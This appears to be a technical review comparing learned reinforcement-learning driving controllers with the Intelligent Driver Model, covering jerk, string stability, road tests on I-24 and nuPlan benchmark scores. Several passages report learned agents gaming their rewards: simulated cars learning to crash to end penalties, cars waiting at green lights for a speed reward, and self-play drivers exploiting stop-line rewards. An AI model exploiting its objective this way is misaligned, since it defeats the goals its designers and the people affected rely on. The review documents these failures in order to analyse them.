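| Braking builds up to 3 m/s² over 3 s and fades over 3 s | 0.06 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ | 0.06 m²/s⁶ |
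| Braking jumps to 3 m/s² in one step and later back to zero in one step | 0.06 m/s³ | 30 m/s³ | 1.8 m²/s⁶ |
| Acceleration flips back and forth by 0.1 m/s² at every step | 1 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ | 1 m²/s⁶ |

A gentle stop and a violent one can have the same mean jerk. A low mean is good evidence that a driver makes few needless corrections, but that driver may still make a few violent stops. The highest jerk or the mean squared jerk would show them.

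### How a jerk penalty shapes the driver

At each time step, Hart and colleagues subtract 0.004 × (jerk/2)² from the reward, which strongly discourages jolts but hardly affects ordinary driving. A jerk of 2 m/s³ lowers the reward by 0.004 points, less than 1% of the 0.5 points available for keeping the ideal gap. A jerk of 20 m/s³, which changes the acceleration by 2 m/s² in a single step, lowers it by 0.4 points, or 80% of those 0.5 points.

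The jerk penalty also discourages sudden braking in an emergency. Going from no braking to the full 9 m/s² in one step produces a jerk of 90 m/s³ and a penalty of 8.1 points, while the safety term subtracts at most 1 point per step. Building up to the same braking over a full second reduces the penalty to 0.81 points, but a car travelling at 15 m/s then needs about 7 m more to stop. This helps explain why the learned driver braked gradually behind a leader that braked at full force, with a jerk above 1.5 m/s³ only at the start.

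The IDM has no jerk term, but it usually brakes gradually because the speeds and gap it responds to can't jump while it follows one leader. A cut-in changes the gap instantly, so it can make the braking change abruptly. If an IDM car with the worked example's values is following steadily at 12 m/s when its leader starts braking at 2 m/s², the IDM car's calculated jerk is about 0.7 m/s³ at first.

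Other designers penalise jerk much more heavily. In the comfort mode of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, the reward subtracts the full square of the jerk. If the paper measures jerk in m/s³, a jerk of 2 m/s³ subtracts 4 points, 1,000 times the penalty in Hart and colleagues' reward. The headway and speed terms together can add only about 2.5 points, so the reward strongly favours steady acceleration.

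A designer can also restrict the driver to comfortable actions, as *Comfort by Construction* (2026) does. Such a limit has to allow for emergencies, because a jerk limit that made no allowance for them multiplied collisions in Liu and colleagues' motorway test.

### Learned driver, cruise control and humans on I-80

Zhu and colleagues tested their learned driver on the 403 stretches of I-80 traffic they had kept out of training. They compared it with the recorded human drivers and with an adaptive cruise control that uses model-predictive control. At every time step, this controller plans its accelerations for the next second to keep the gap error, relative speed and jerk small, but applies only the first.

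| Driver | Mean jerk | Average headway |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.63 m/s³ | 1.24 s |
| Model-predictive cruise control | 0.70 m/s³ | 1.23 s |
| Human | 1.73 m/s³ | 1.61 s |

The learned driver had about a third of the humans' mean jerk even though it followed more closely, so a longer gap can't explain its smoothness. But the human figure is probably too high. With a mean jerk of 1.73 m/s³, a driver's acceleration would change by a total of 26 m/s² in 15 s, as much as braking at 3 m/s² and fully releasing the brakes more than four times. Some of that is probably measurement error, because small errors in a recorded position become large errors in jerk. The simulated cars' own positions have no such error.

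The comparison with cruise control is fairer, because both cars are simulated and keep almost the same gap. The learned driver's advantage in this comparison is only 10%. Zhu and colleagues report one set of weights for the cruise controller, in which a jerk of 4 m/s³ counts as much as a gap error of 1 m. A higher weight on jerk might have made the cruise controller smoother than the learned driver.

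The learned driver needed 20.7 s of computing time for all 403 events, compared with 5,306 s for the cruise control, which has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The learned driver has no such advantage over the IDM, which is a single formula.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the IDM, so their results can't show whether the learned driver brakes more smoothly than the IDM does.

### A deep Q-network against the IDM with lane changing

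Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, compare a learned driver with the IDM combined with the MOBIL lane-changing rule. Their driver uses a parametrized deep Q-network, in which one network proposes forward and sideways accelerations for each of three choices (change left, stay or change right) and another estimates which choice will earn the most reward.

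In all four scenarios, the test car starts behind a slow leader on a two-lane road, with another car beside it. MOBIL can't change lanes while that car is there. The learned driver accelerates past the car beside it and moves into the gap ahead. The third scenario requires two lane changes, and in the fourth the cars further ahead vary their speed.

The comfort score is the mean squared acceleration, forward and sideways combined. The safety score is the highest value of 1 divided by the time-to-collision. Lower scores are better on both measures.

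| Scenario | Comfort, IDM + MOBIL | Comfort, learned | Inverse TTC, IDM + MOBIL | Inverse TTC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.712 | 0.599 | 0.214 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 1.596 | 0.616 | 0.214 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 2.325 | 1.260 | 0.214 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 2.453 | 0.947 | 0.214 | 0.076 |

The learned driver is better in every row, with a mean squared acceleration between 46% and 84% lower than the IDM's. However, this is little evidence about braking. The IDM car has its worst comfort score in the first scenario, where the new lane is empty and the car only has to speed up. That score corresponds to a typical acceleration of 1.9 m/s². With the textbook maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the IDM could not speed up that hard, so the car either had a much higher setting or braked hard at some point. Zhang and colleagues do not give their IDM parameters. A lower maximum acceleration might have removed much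 of the difference.

Mean squared acceleration also does not measure jerk. A car that brakes at a steady 2 m/s² scores 4, while one that constantly switches between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s² scores 0.25 and would feel far worse. The learned driver's reward has no term for acceleration or jerk, so its better score is a side effect of the reward's other terms.

The safety difference is hard to interpret. An inverse TTC of 0.214 is a TTC of 4.7 s, which is longer than the 4 s at which Zhu and colleagues' penalty begins. As printed, the formula compares forward speeds only when the cars are in different lanes, and gives no value for two cars close together in the same lane, where a rear-end collision would happen. The IDM car's score is identical in all four scenarios, so it probably comes from a moment they share, such as the lane change, when the car follows a fixed path.

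### Two algorithms at a traffic light

The 2025 signalised-intersection study trained one driver with DDPG and another with soft actor-critic (SAC), using the same reward. The lead vehicles came from drone recordings of a junction in Athens and from a random process. The study modelled a red light as a stationary car at the stop line. In tests behind 63 recorded lead vehicles, mean jerk was 0.63 m/s³ for the DDPG driver and 3.25 m/s³ for the SAC driver.

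With this study's time step of 0.04 s, the SAC driver's figure corresponds to an average change in acceleration of only 0.13 m/s² per step. Many small corrections could therefore produce this figure, and the plots show the SAC driver's acceleration fluctuating as the car approaches a braking leader.

The paper also reports that jerk was below the comfortable limit of 1.5 m/s³ for 9.52% of the time with DDPG, 30.16% with SAC and 31.75% with human drivers. These figures must describe jerk above the limit, because DDPG could not average 0.63 m/s³ if it exceeded 1.5 m/s³ for 90% of the time. They also exactly match 6, 19 and 20 of the 63 test drives, so they probably count drives whose average jerk exceeded the limit. If so, and if the drives were about equally long, SAC's 19 uncomfortable drives averaged more than 7 m/s³, while most of its other drives may have been fairly smooth.

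The reward may have suited DDPG better. The reward's jerk penalty uses the same fourth root as *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, so a driver best avoids the penalty by keeping acceleration exactly constant for as long as possible. The SAC driver also had a larger network than the DDPG driver, with five layers of 128 neurons instead of three layers of 30, so the algorithm was not the only difference. The study has no IDM baseline.

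### How a braking wave grows

When a leader slows briefly, its follower has to slow too, and so does every car behind. A driver who reacts late lets the gap shrink too far and has to brake harder than the car ahead did. If the leader slows by 2 m/s and each follower slows by 10% more than the car in front of it, the tenth follower slows by 5.2 m/s. If each slows by 10% less, the tenth slows by 0.7 m/s.

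A line of cars is string-stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it travels back through the line. *NOVA* (2026), which proposes new car-following formulas, measures this by dividing the largest speed disturbance at the rear of the line by the largest at the front. A ratio below 1 means the disturbance shrank. For an IDM calibrated on recorded traffic, the ratio was 1.72, so the disturbance grew by 72%.

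### When the IDM is string-stable

Whether the IDM damps a wave depends on its parameters. For small disturbances at speeds well below the desired speed, the standard stability condition works out as

aT² + √(a/b) × vT ≥ s₀ + vT

where a is the maximum acceleration, b the comfortable deceleration, T the desired time gap, s₀ the minimum gap and v the speed. Near standstill it reduces to a ≥ s₀/T², the condition that Zhou and colleagues give for low speeds. The table applies it to four sets of parameters. The line is stable if the first number in a pair is at least as large as the second.

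| IDM parameters | Near standstill | At 10 m/s | String-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4.5 and 2 | 19.5 and 17 | yes |
| 2000 paper | 1.9 and 2 | 12.5 and 18 | no |
| Textbook, motorway | 1.0 and 2 | 9.2 and 12 | no |
| Fitted to Naples drivers | 3.0 and 4.9 | 14.3 and 13.2 | only above about 6.5 m/s |

The IDM parameter values from 2000 fail the test, which is consistent with the model's purpose of reproducing traffic jams. The worked example's values pass at every speed, so Hart and colleagues' default IDM also damps small disturbances.

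The simplest way to make a line of IDM cars more stable is to raise the parameter a. It multiplies the braking term as well as the acceleration, so each follower corrects its gap sooner. *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) found that, with its other parameters fixed, the IDM was stable at any traffic density once a reached 1.68 m/s². *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) puts the stability limit at roughly a = 1.1 m/s² for a speed of 11 m/s and a time gap of 1.6 s. A longer time gap T also helps, as *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) found by testing 2,500 combinations of a and T in a model based on the IDM.

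The condition implies that a larger b makes the IDM less stable, because it weakens the reaction to closing speed, although Zhou and colleagues write that a larger b makes the model more stable too. If b in the worked example rises from 2 to 6 m/s², the left side of the condition at 5 m/s falls from 12 to 8.8, below the 9.5 needed for stability. The unstable IDM in *NOVA* had a b of 6 m/s², which probably contributed to its poor result.

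A line of cars that passes the test can still become unstable if its drivers are imperfect. In *Stochastic factors and string stability of traffic flow* (2022), an IDM line with a = 1.5 m/s² was stable until the simulation added small random variations to the driving. Delays in sensors and brakes can have the same effect, which is one reason researchers have also tested wave damping on real roads.

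### Five learned followers in a line

Hart and colleagues put five copies of their learned driver in a line behind a randomly generated leader, then behind a leader recorded in Naples. In both tests, accelerations varied less towards the back of the line, so the last follower had the smoothest ride. When they mixed drivers with target time gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s, acceleration and jerk also decreased along the line, regardless of the cars' order.

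The random leader makes the first follower look better than it is, because almost any car would drive more smoothly than a leader that changes speed so abruptly. The continued improvement from the first follower to the fifth is better evidence of damping.

In the Naples test, the first three learned followers also accelerated and braked less than the three human drivers who had followed the same leader. But Hart and colleagues did not run five IDM cars behind either leader, and their default IDM is also string-stable for small disturbances, so the tests don't show that the learned driver damps waves better than the IDM.

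They call their driver "unconditionally string stable", but simulations with a few leaders can't establish that. A stronger test would measure how the network's acceleration responds to small changes in speed and gap, then check whether those responses meet the same kind of condition as for the IDM at every speed. Their 2024 paper, *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning*, reports that a similar driver remained string-stable even when the leader braked at full force.

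### A leader with an oscillating speed

Shi and colleagues compared the IDM directly with learned drivers, including their bilateral ones, which also observe the car behind. They simulated a line of cars travelling at 20 m/s on a straight road and made the leader's speed oscillate. They included the models from their loop test and added a simple cruise-control formula that responds only to the car ahead. The formula sets acceleration to a weighted sum of the gap error and the relative speed.

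The test was run with target headways of 1.26 s and 0.8 s. Three of the formulas don't use the target headway, so their results are the same for both values.

| Driver | Headway, target 1.26 s | Mean jerk | Headway, target 0.8 s | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.68 s | 0.236 m/s³ | 1.16 s | 0.368 m/s³ |
| Gipps | 1.59 s | 1.610 m/s³ | 1.59 s | 1.610 m/s³ |
| Bilateral formula | 1.36 s | 0.300 m/s³ | 1.36 s | 0.300 m/s³ |
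| Cruise-control formula | 0.99 s | 0.289 m/s³ | 0.99 s | 0.289 m/s³ |
| Learned, looks only ahead | 1.34 s | 0.352 m/s³ | 0.99 s | 0.278 m/s³ |
| Learned, bilateral, trained centrally | 1.37 s | 0.650 m/s³ | 1.01 s | 0.392 m/s³ |
| Learned, bilateral, distributed training | 1.18 s | 0.057 m/s³ | 0.83 s | 0.345 m/s³ |

With the 1.26 s target, the bilateral driver with distributed training had 76% less jerk than the IDM, compared with 29% less on the loop (0.163 against 0.229 m/s³). The other two learned drivers had more jerk than the IDM at this target. With the 0.8 s target, the best bilateral driver's jerk rose sixfold. That driver was still slightly smoother than the IDM, but less smooth than the bilateral formula, the cruise-control formula and the learned driver that looks only ahead.

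Shi and colleagues conclude that the bilateral driver with distributed training damps disturbances best. They judge this mainly from plots of the cars' positions and do not report how much the oscillation shrank from the front of the line to the back. Average jerk cannot replace that measurement, because a line of cars can have low average jerk while the disturbance still grows towards the rear. They also list the IDM as not providing stability, but do not give the values of a and b on which its stability depends.

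### Learning, gap or reward?

In Shi and colleagues' two tests, the IDM with the shorter target kept a headway of 1.16 s, and the best bilateral driver with the longer target kept 1.18 s. If the leader oscillated in the same way in both tests, the bilateral driver had 85% less jerk at nearly the same headway, so a longer gap does not explain the reduction.

Learning alone explains little of the bilateral driver's lower jerk. At a headway of 0.99 s, the learned driver that looks only ahead had just 4% less jerk than the cruise-control formula, which also looks only ahead. Information about the car behind may have helped the bilateral driver, but the centrally trained version had the same information and reward, and its jerk was 11 times as high with the 1.26 s target. Much of the bilateral driver's advantage therefore depended on how well its training had worked.

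A longer gap makes smooth driving easier, as Hart and colleagues found when they varied their driver's target time gap. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the IDM's jerk rose by 56% when its target headway fell from 1.26 to 0.8 s. A study that lets the IDM keep a longer gap than the learned driver therefore gives the IDM an advantage in comfort.

The reward matters most when it leaves comfort out, as it did for Liu and He's jerky learned drivers. It is less clear how large a comfort penalty should be, because none of these studies varied only its weight and reported the effect on jerk. A study that did both, with several training runs per weight and an IDM car kept at the same actual gap, would separate the three explanations.

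## Tests with real vehicles and in full driving simulators

Nearly every comparison between the IDM and a learned driver takes place in a simulation where the car does exactly what the formula or the network commands. On real roads, brakes respond late, sensors make errors and other drivers react. A few learned controllers have driven real cars, but without an IDM car for comparison. Tests in full driving simulators compare learned planners directly with a planner built on the IDM, and the best learned planners now score higher.

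### Recorded and synthetic leaders

The main car-following comparisons all simulate the follower. They differ in where the leader's motion comes from.

| Leader's motion | Tests |
|---|---|
| Recorded on a road | Zhu and colleagues (I-80 and Shanghai); Hart and colleagues (15 Naples leaders); Chen and colleagues (*FollowNet*); Liu and colleagues (I-80 and highD) |
| Synthetic | Hart and colleagues (full-braking leader); Shi and colleagues (ten-car loop and oscillating leader); *SECRM-2D*; *SEIDM*; Yan and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |

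The collision-free results from Naples and *FollowNet* therefore come from tests that used the speeds of real lead vehicles, while the results on full braking and most of those on safety overrides come from scripted scenarios.

### Delays, sensor errors and leaders that never react

Wen, Zheng and colleagues make the usual assumptions in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*: the car receives exact speeds and gaps, it reaches any acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² instantly, and the car ahead replays a recording from Waymo's data.

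A real car responds to an acceleration command after a short delay, and its acceleration then approaches the commanded value gradually. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a delay of 0.2 s. They use a time constant of 0.1 s for a hybrid Toyota Prius and 0.5 s for a petrol Volvo S60. The time constant is the time the car needs, after the delay, to complete 63% of the change in acceleration.

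These delays are short, but they matter in an emergency. In the example state (15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 5 m/s), a 0.2 s delay and a 0.5 s time constant raise the braking the follower must command from 2.5 to about 3.7 m/s², which is more than Zhu and colleagues' driver can command.

Complete cruise-control systems are slower still. Raju (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Car-Following Models and Controller Formulations*, cites response times of 1.7 to 2.5 s measured on the road. The follower in the example would be 3 m from the leader after 1.7 s and would hit it after 2 s. These times are for ordinary following, so a separate emergency-braking system might well act sooner. Raju also cites a test of seven cars with commercial cruise control, in which a speed change of 6 mph by the first car grew to 25 mph by the last, or by about 27% per car.

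Raju tested a cruise-control formula, the IDM, and a neural network that imitates recorded driving. Each was combined with several low-level controllers, which turn a target speed into throttle and braking. The choice of controller significantly affected how the car drove. This test was also a simulation, and the network did not use reinforcement learning.

A program can average several sensor readings to remove noise, but the average describes the recent past, so the car reacts later.

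The replayed leader is the least serious of the three omissions when one car follows another, because drivers respond mainly to the traffic ahead. The missing car behind matters more, because a simulated follower can brake as hard as possible without being hit from behind. Wen and colleagues add a simulated human driver behind their car, and find that the learned controller may perform worse than it could if the simulated driver doesn't reflect how people change their driving behind an automated car.

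### What a delay does to a learned driver

Lin and colleagues trained a driver with DDPG on a car that responds instantly, then used it to control a car with delayed responses. The task was easy because the leader held 30 m/s and the follower started at 27.5 m/s with a gap only 2.5 m too long.

The driver did slightly worse with only the 0.2 s delay, and took longer to reach the right gap with only the 0.5 s time constant. With both, the gap kept swinging between 0.22 m too short and 0.73 m too long. These errors are harmless at motorway speed, but the car kept speeding up and slowing down behind a leader driving at constant speed.

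To remedy this, Lin and colleagues gave the network two more inputs, the car's actual acceleration and the commands that the network had issued but the car had not yet carried out, and trained the driver on the delayed car. The resulting driver came close to the best possible solution, which they calculated separately, but it needed a larger network and 50% more training steps. Zhu and colleagues' driver receives neither of these inputs, and Hart and colleagues' receives only the acceleration, so both would probably need retraining before they could control a real car well.

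### Learned and model-predictive cruise control

In a second paper, *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) gave a learned driver and a model-predictive controller the same objective. It penalized gap error, strong acceleration or braking, and jerk at each step, with equal weights. The target time gap was 1 s, and both controllers could brake at up to 3 m/s². They trained the learned driver three times and kept the best version.

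They then calculated the lowest possible cost for each 20 s test by optimising the whole drive at once. The leader held a constant speed.

| Starting gap | Learned driver's extra cost | Model-predictive controller's extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 m of the target, as in training | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10–20 m too short, as after a cut-in | 17.2% | 0.0% |

The learned driver's extra cost grew steadily as the starting gap moved further from the training range. The controller has no training range because it calculates each response from a model of the car. The IDM, which Lin and colleagues did not test, has no training range either. The extra cost directly measures how a learned driver performs outside the states it has practised, although it is not a collision rate.

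The controller did this well only when it planned far enough ahead. From one starting state, its cost was nearly 15 times the optimum when it planned 2.7 s ahead, but only 2.2% above the optimum at 2.8 s. The drop was so sharp partly because of the cost formula, and a squared cost gave a smoother change. Zhu and colleagues' learned driver narrowly beat their cruise controller on jerk, but that controller planned just one second ahead. Planning further ahead might have reversed the result.

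Planning was far slower than running a network, as in Zhu and colleagues' test. With a 5 s horizon, planning took 182 s of computing time for a 20 s drive, compared with 0.7 s for the network.

The ranking of the model-predictive and reinforcement-learning controllers changed when the simulated car became more realistic. At control delays of up to 0.2 s, they had similar cost-function values. At 0.4 s, a delay typical of a diesel truck, the model-predictive car oscillated while the learned one settled. Another test put a detailed model of a Prius, including its engine, motors and power limit, behind lead vehicles that followed three standard US test cycles.

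| Test cycle | Extra cost of model-predictive control | Highest jerk, learned | Highest jerk, model-predictive | Largest gap shortfall, learned | Largest gap shortfall, model-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 52.2% | 2.8 m/s³ | 13.7 m/s³ | 0.9 m | 0.6 m |
| City | 7.5% | 13.7 m/s³ | 24.0 m/s³ | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |
| Aggressive | 22.2% | 22.6 m/s³ | 31.3 m/s³ | 2.2 m | 1.2 m |

The learned driver had a lower total cost because it drove more smoothly, although the controller stayed closer to the target gap. Lin and colleagues conclude that the learned driver copes better with errors in the model of the car. However, their controller did not account for the 0.2 s delay, and engineers can include a delay they know about. A fairer conclusion is that an unmodelled delay worsens a planning controller's performance more than this learned driver's, at least when the car ahead follows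 a script.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

From November 14 to 18, 2022, the CIRCLES project sent a fleet of partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the size of the mixed fleet as 100 vehicles. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controller in the fleet's Nissan Rogues.

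That controller changed only two settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap, which has three levels of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s. The factory system then decided how hard to accelerate or brake. The network received a signal when the vehicle ahead was within about 80 m, but not the distance to it. Jang and colleagues left the distance out so that the controller could run on many more cars.

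The shortest gap setting therefore limited how closely the car would follow. The controller could open a longer gap by setting a speed below that of the car ahead. A central server suggested target speeds based on traffic further ahead. Because drivers had complained about the ride, another rule kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed.

Jang and colleagues had first developed a controller that commanded acceleration directly. The reward in the first version only subtracted points, for fuel use and for acceleration, so every extra second of driving lowered the score. Simulated cars learned to crash because that ended the penalties. Adding a point per time step in the second version did not stop the crashes. They stopped in the third version, which also counted the fuel used by the 24 simulated cars behind and used a longer time horizon.

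This controller also had a safety override, which braked at 3 m/s² when the gap fell below

6 × [v × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_L]

with the follower's speed v and the leader's speed v_L in m/s. It is a time-to-collision limit of 6 s, but it overstates the follower's speed on purpose, so that it also works at equal speeds. At 15 m/s the override then acts below 18 m, so it would catch the 5 m tailgating that an ordinary TTC limit misses.

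### The IDM in the I-24 simulations

This project used the IDM only in computer simulations, where Jang and colleagues used it to represent human drivers behind lead vehicles recorded on I-24. In one test, ten automated cars drove among 190 IDM cars. The fuel economy of all 200 cars was 12.67% better when the learned acceleration controller drove the ten automated cars than when the IDM drove them.

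The learned cars kept longer gaps than the IDM cars and used the space to absorb the leader's braking. Hart and colleagues found the opposite behind the Naples leaders. The difference comes from the IDM's parameters. With Jang and colleagues' values, the IDM's equilibrium gap at 10 m/s is 14.4 m, barely above the 14 m at which the learned driver's override brakes.

The team also chose IDM parameters that make speed disturbances grow, because they wanted realistic traffic jams. A 12.67% gain over such an IDM does not show that learning beats an IDM set up to drive smoothly. The controller used on the road had a smaller gain, 9.1%, in a simulated jam with 4% automated cars.

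### What the road test measured

On Monday, more than 80 Nissans ran the factory cruise control. Bad weather kept most of the fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned controller ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, but the server was down for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday's test, with 100 cars, had no reported faults.

The cars also had small sensor problems that a simulator would not have produced. The controller was supposed to work only on westbound cars, and an early version judged direction from changes in each car's satellite-measured position. In stationary traffic, noise in these readings made some cars seem to be going the other way. The cars also did not report their own acceleration, so the software estimated it as an average over the last 0.4 s, which was about 0.2 s out of date.

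A system of 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on 4.2 miles of the road. Jang and colleagues could not measure what the traffic would have done without the controlled cars, and the days differed too much to compare, so they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed. On Friday, a combined measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 29% lower within 300 m of a controlled car (10.23) than between 300 and 600 m (14.40).

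Vehicles close behind a controlled car also used less fuel per second, according to a model that estimates consumption from speed and acceleration. But these vehicles were slower on average, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it burns no less per mile. The evidence for smoother speeds is therefore better than the evidence for fuel savings, and Jang and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

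Some of their plots use Tuesday as the day without automated cars, although their schedule lists eight cars running the learned controller that day. Eight cars are too few to matter much, but the weather may have changed how everyone else drove.

The test could not show whether the controller prevents collisions. The fleet drove 22,752 miles in the five days, and at the average US crash rate, only 0.04 crashes would be expected over that distance. Even a much longer test would mostly have measured the factory cruise control, because that system did the braking.

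An earlier test on the same road used four cars with learned controllers. Jang and colleagues report that when they replayed the recorded motion of the lead vehicles in their simulator, the simulated cars behaved much like the real ones. This supports using the simulator to study ordinary traffic, but not emergencies, which a test with only four cars is unlikely to have included.

### A learned driver in a Toyota

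Huang and colleagues tested a learned driver that gave its own acceleration commands, first in a simulator, then with real control hardware and finally in a car. The driver used one network to control speed and another to control steering.

The first stage used CarSim, which models the physics of the vehicle in detail. The synthetic leader drove at 10 to 100 km/h and never braked harder than 1.5 m/s². The learned car followed at a short headway of about 0.9 s and kept its time to collision (TTC) above 2 s. Huang and colleagues call it safer than an adaptive model-predictive controller, whose TTC often fell towards "a dangerously low 3-second margin". These figures do not support the claim, because 3 s is a larger margin than the 2 s reported for the learned car.

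In the second stage, a vehicle control unit exchanged signals with the simulated car over the kind of data network that real cars use. Delays and rounding on that network made the steering slightly jittery. The headway was about 1 s.

In the last stage, Huang and colleagues put the driver in a Toyota Corolla Cross with a camera and radar and tested it in real expressway traffic. The headway was again about 0.9 s. The car stayed within 0.35 m of the lane centre, with small steering oscillations that they attribute to slow actuators.

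The car kept the same headway on the road as in the simulator, which is encouraging. In both, the headway was well below the reward's 1.5 s target, so the fault probably lies in the reward or the training and not in the hardware. Huang and colleagues do not give the distance driven, and they ran the comparison controller only in simulation.

None of these road tests used both an IDM controller and a learned one in the same car. Such a trial would be fairly simple on a test track, with a lead car that repeats the same speed profile for both controllers.

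### The IDM inside a full driving planner

nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city driving, tests more than car-following. The planner also has to follow a route, stay on the road and deal with traffic from all sides. According to *Mosaic* (2026), nuPlan's standard Val14 test has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. In each scenario, the planner can earn up to 100 points for progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, but an at-fault collision or another serious violation reduces the score to zero.

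The test has two forms. In the first, the other road users replay their recorded movements and ignore the planner's car. The second starts from a recording, but the IDM then controls the surrounding cars, so they brake for the planner's car.

The IDM can also be the planner. PDM-Closed, a 2023 planner, uses it to propose several paths and speeds along the lane's centre line. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), PDM-Closed then simulates and scores each proposal and drives the best one. The table gives Val14 scores for PDM-Closed and the plain IDM, both from *MDG* (2025), and for planners that used reinforcement learning.

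| Planner | How it decides | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | formula | 75.60 | 77.33 |
| PDM-Closed | IDM proposals, simulated and scored | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| PlannerRFT | learned, refined by reinforcement learning | – | 84.46 |
| Plan-R1 | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88.98 | 87.69 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Gigaflow | self-play | – | 93.8 |
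| TerraZero | self-play | – | above 93.8 |

PDM-Closed scores about 15 to 17 points more than the IDM it contains, so most of its strength comes from comparing proposals. It also depends on predicting how other vehicles will move. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), its score in replayed traffic fell from 92.84 to 41.07 without predictions, but simply assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed restored it.

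The planner in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) came within about 1.5 points of PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. It is unrelated to *CARL* by Poudel, Li and Li. At each step, the planner receives a reward equal to the share of the route just completed, multiplied by factors below 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision subtracts one point and ends the episode. Because the reward is otherwise never negative, a crash forfeits any reward the car could still have received, whereas the first I-24 controller gained by crashing.

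Jaeger and colleagues wanted to train their driver, CaRL, without the long sums of separate rewards that many other drivers use. With one of those summed rewards, cars in the CARLA simulator sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at a red light earned the maximum speed reward. In CARLA's synthetic towns, CaRL scored 64 and the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73, but the comparison is unfair because PDM-Lite is given advance information about which dangerous situation is coming.

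The planners that beat PDM-Closed learned by self-play, in which copies of the same network drive all or most of the cars. *TerraZero* (2026) reports a higher score than Gigaflow's 93.8 in IDM traffic, without learning from any human driving. Self-play may not be the main reason for these results, however, because *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among replayed and IDM traffic and found no consistent advantage.

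### Collisions, comfort and progress

A planner's total score sets an upper limit on how many scenarios had at-fault collisions, because any scenario with one scores zero. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed could have had such a collision in at most 88 of the 1,118 scenarios, and Gigaflow in at most 69. The true numbers should be well below these limits, since planners also lose points for slow progress and discomfort, so the total scores don't show which planner crashes less.

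The evidence on comfort is less favourable to reinforcement learning. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compared Plan-R1 before and after its reinforcement training. The training raised its nuPlan score and progress but also its peaks in jerk, so a better score can come with a rougher ride. *V-Max* (2025), a training framework for learned drivers, likewise reports that its drivers "still fail to optimize for the comfort metric". The exception, which had learned from human driving, was so cautious that it made poor progress.

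The benchmark's traffic may also favour certain planners. An IDM car brakes hard for anyone who cuts in, so a planner can push in front of it safely, and replayed cars are completely predictable. When *nuPlan-R* replaced the IDM traffic with learned drivers that behave more like people, the rule-based planners lost their advantage and the learned ones improved. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* reports that PDM-Closed scored only 41.88 on interPlan, a harder set of scenarios that still uses IDM traffic. interPlan also counts lane changes, and a planner that builds its proposals around its own lane's centre line probably makes too few of them.

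Self-play has a similar weakness, since each car practises among copies of itself. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes drivers trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for later use on its streets. They drove through the constructed intersection scenarios without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.
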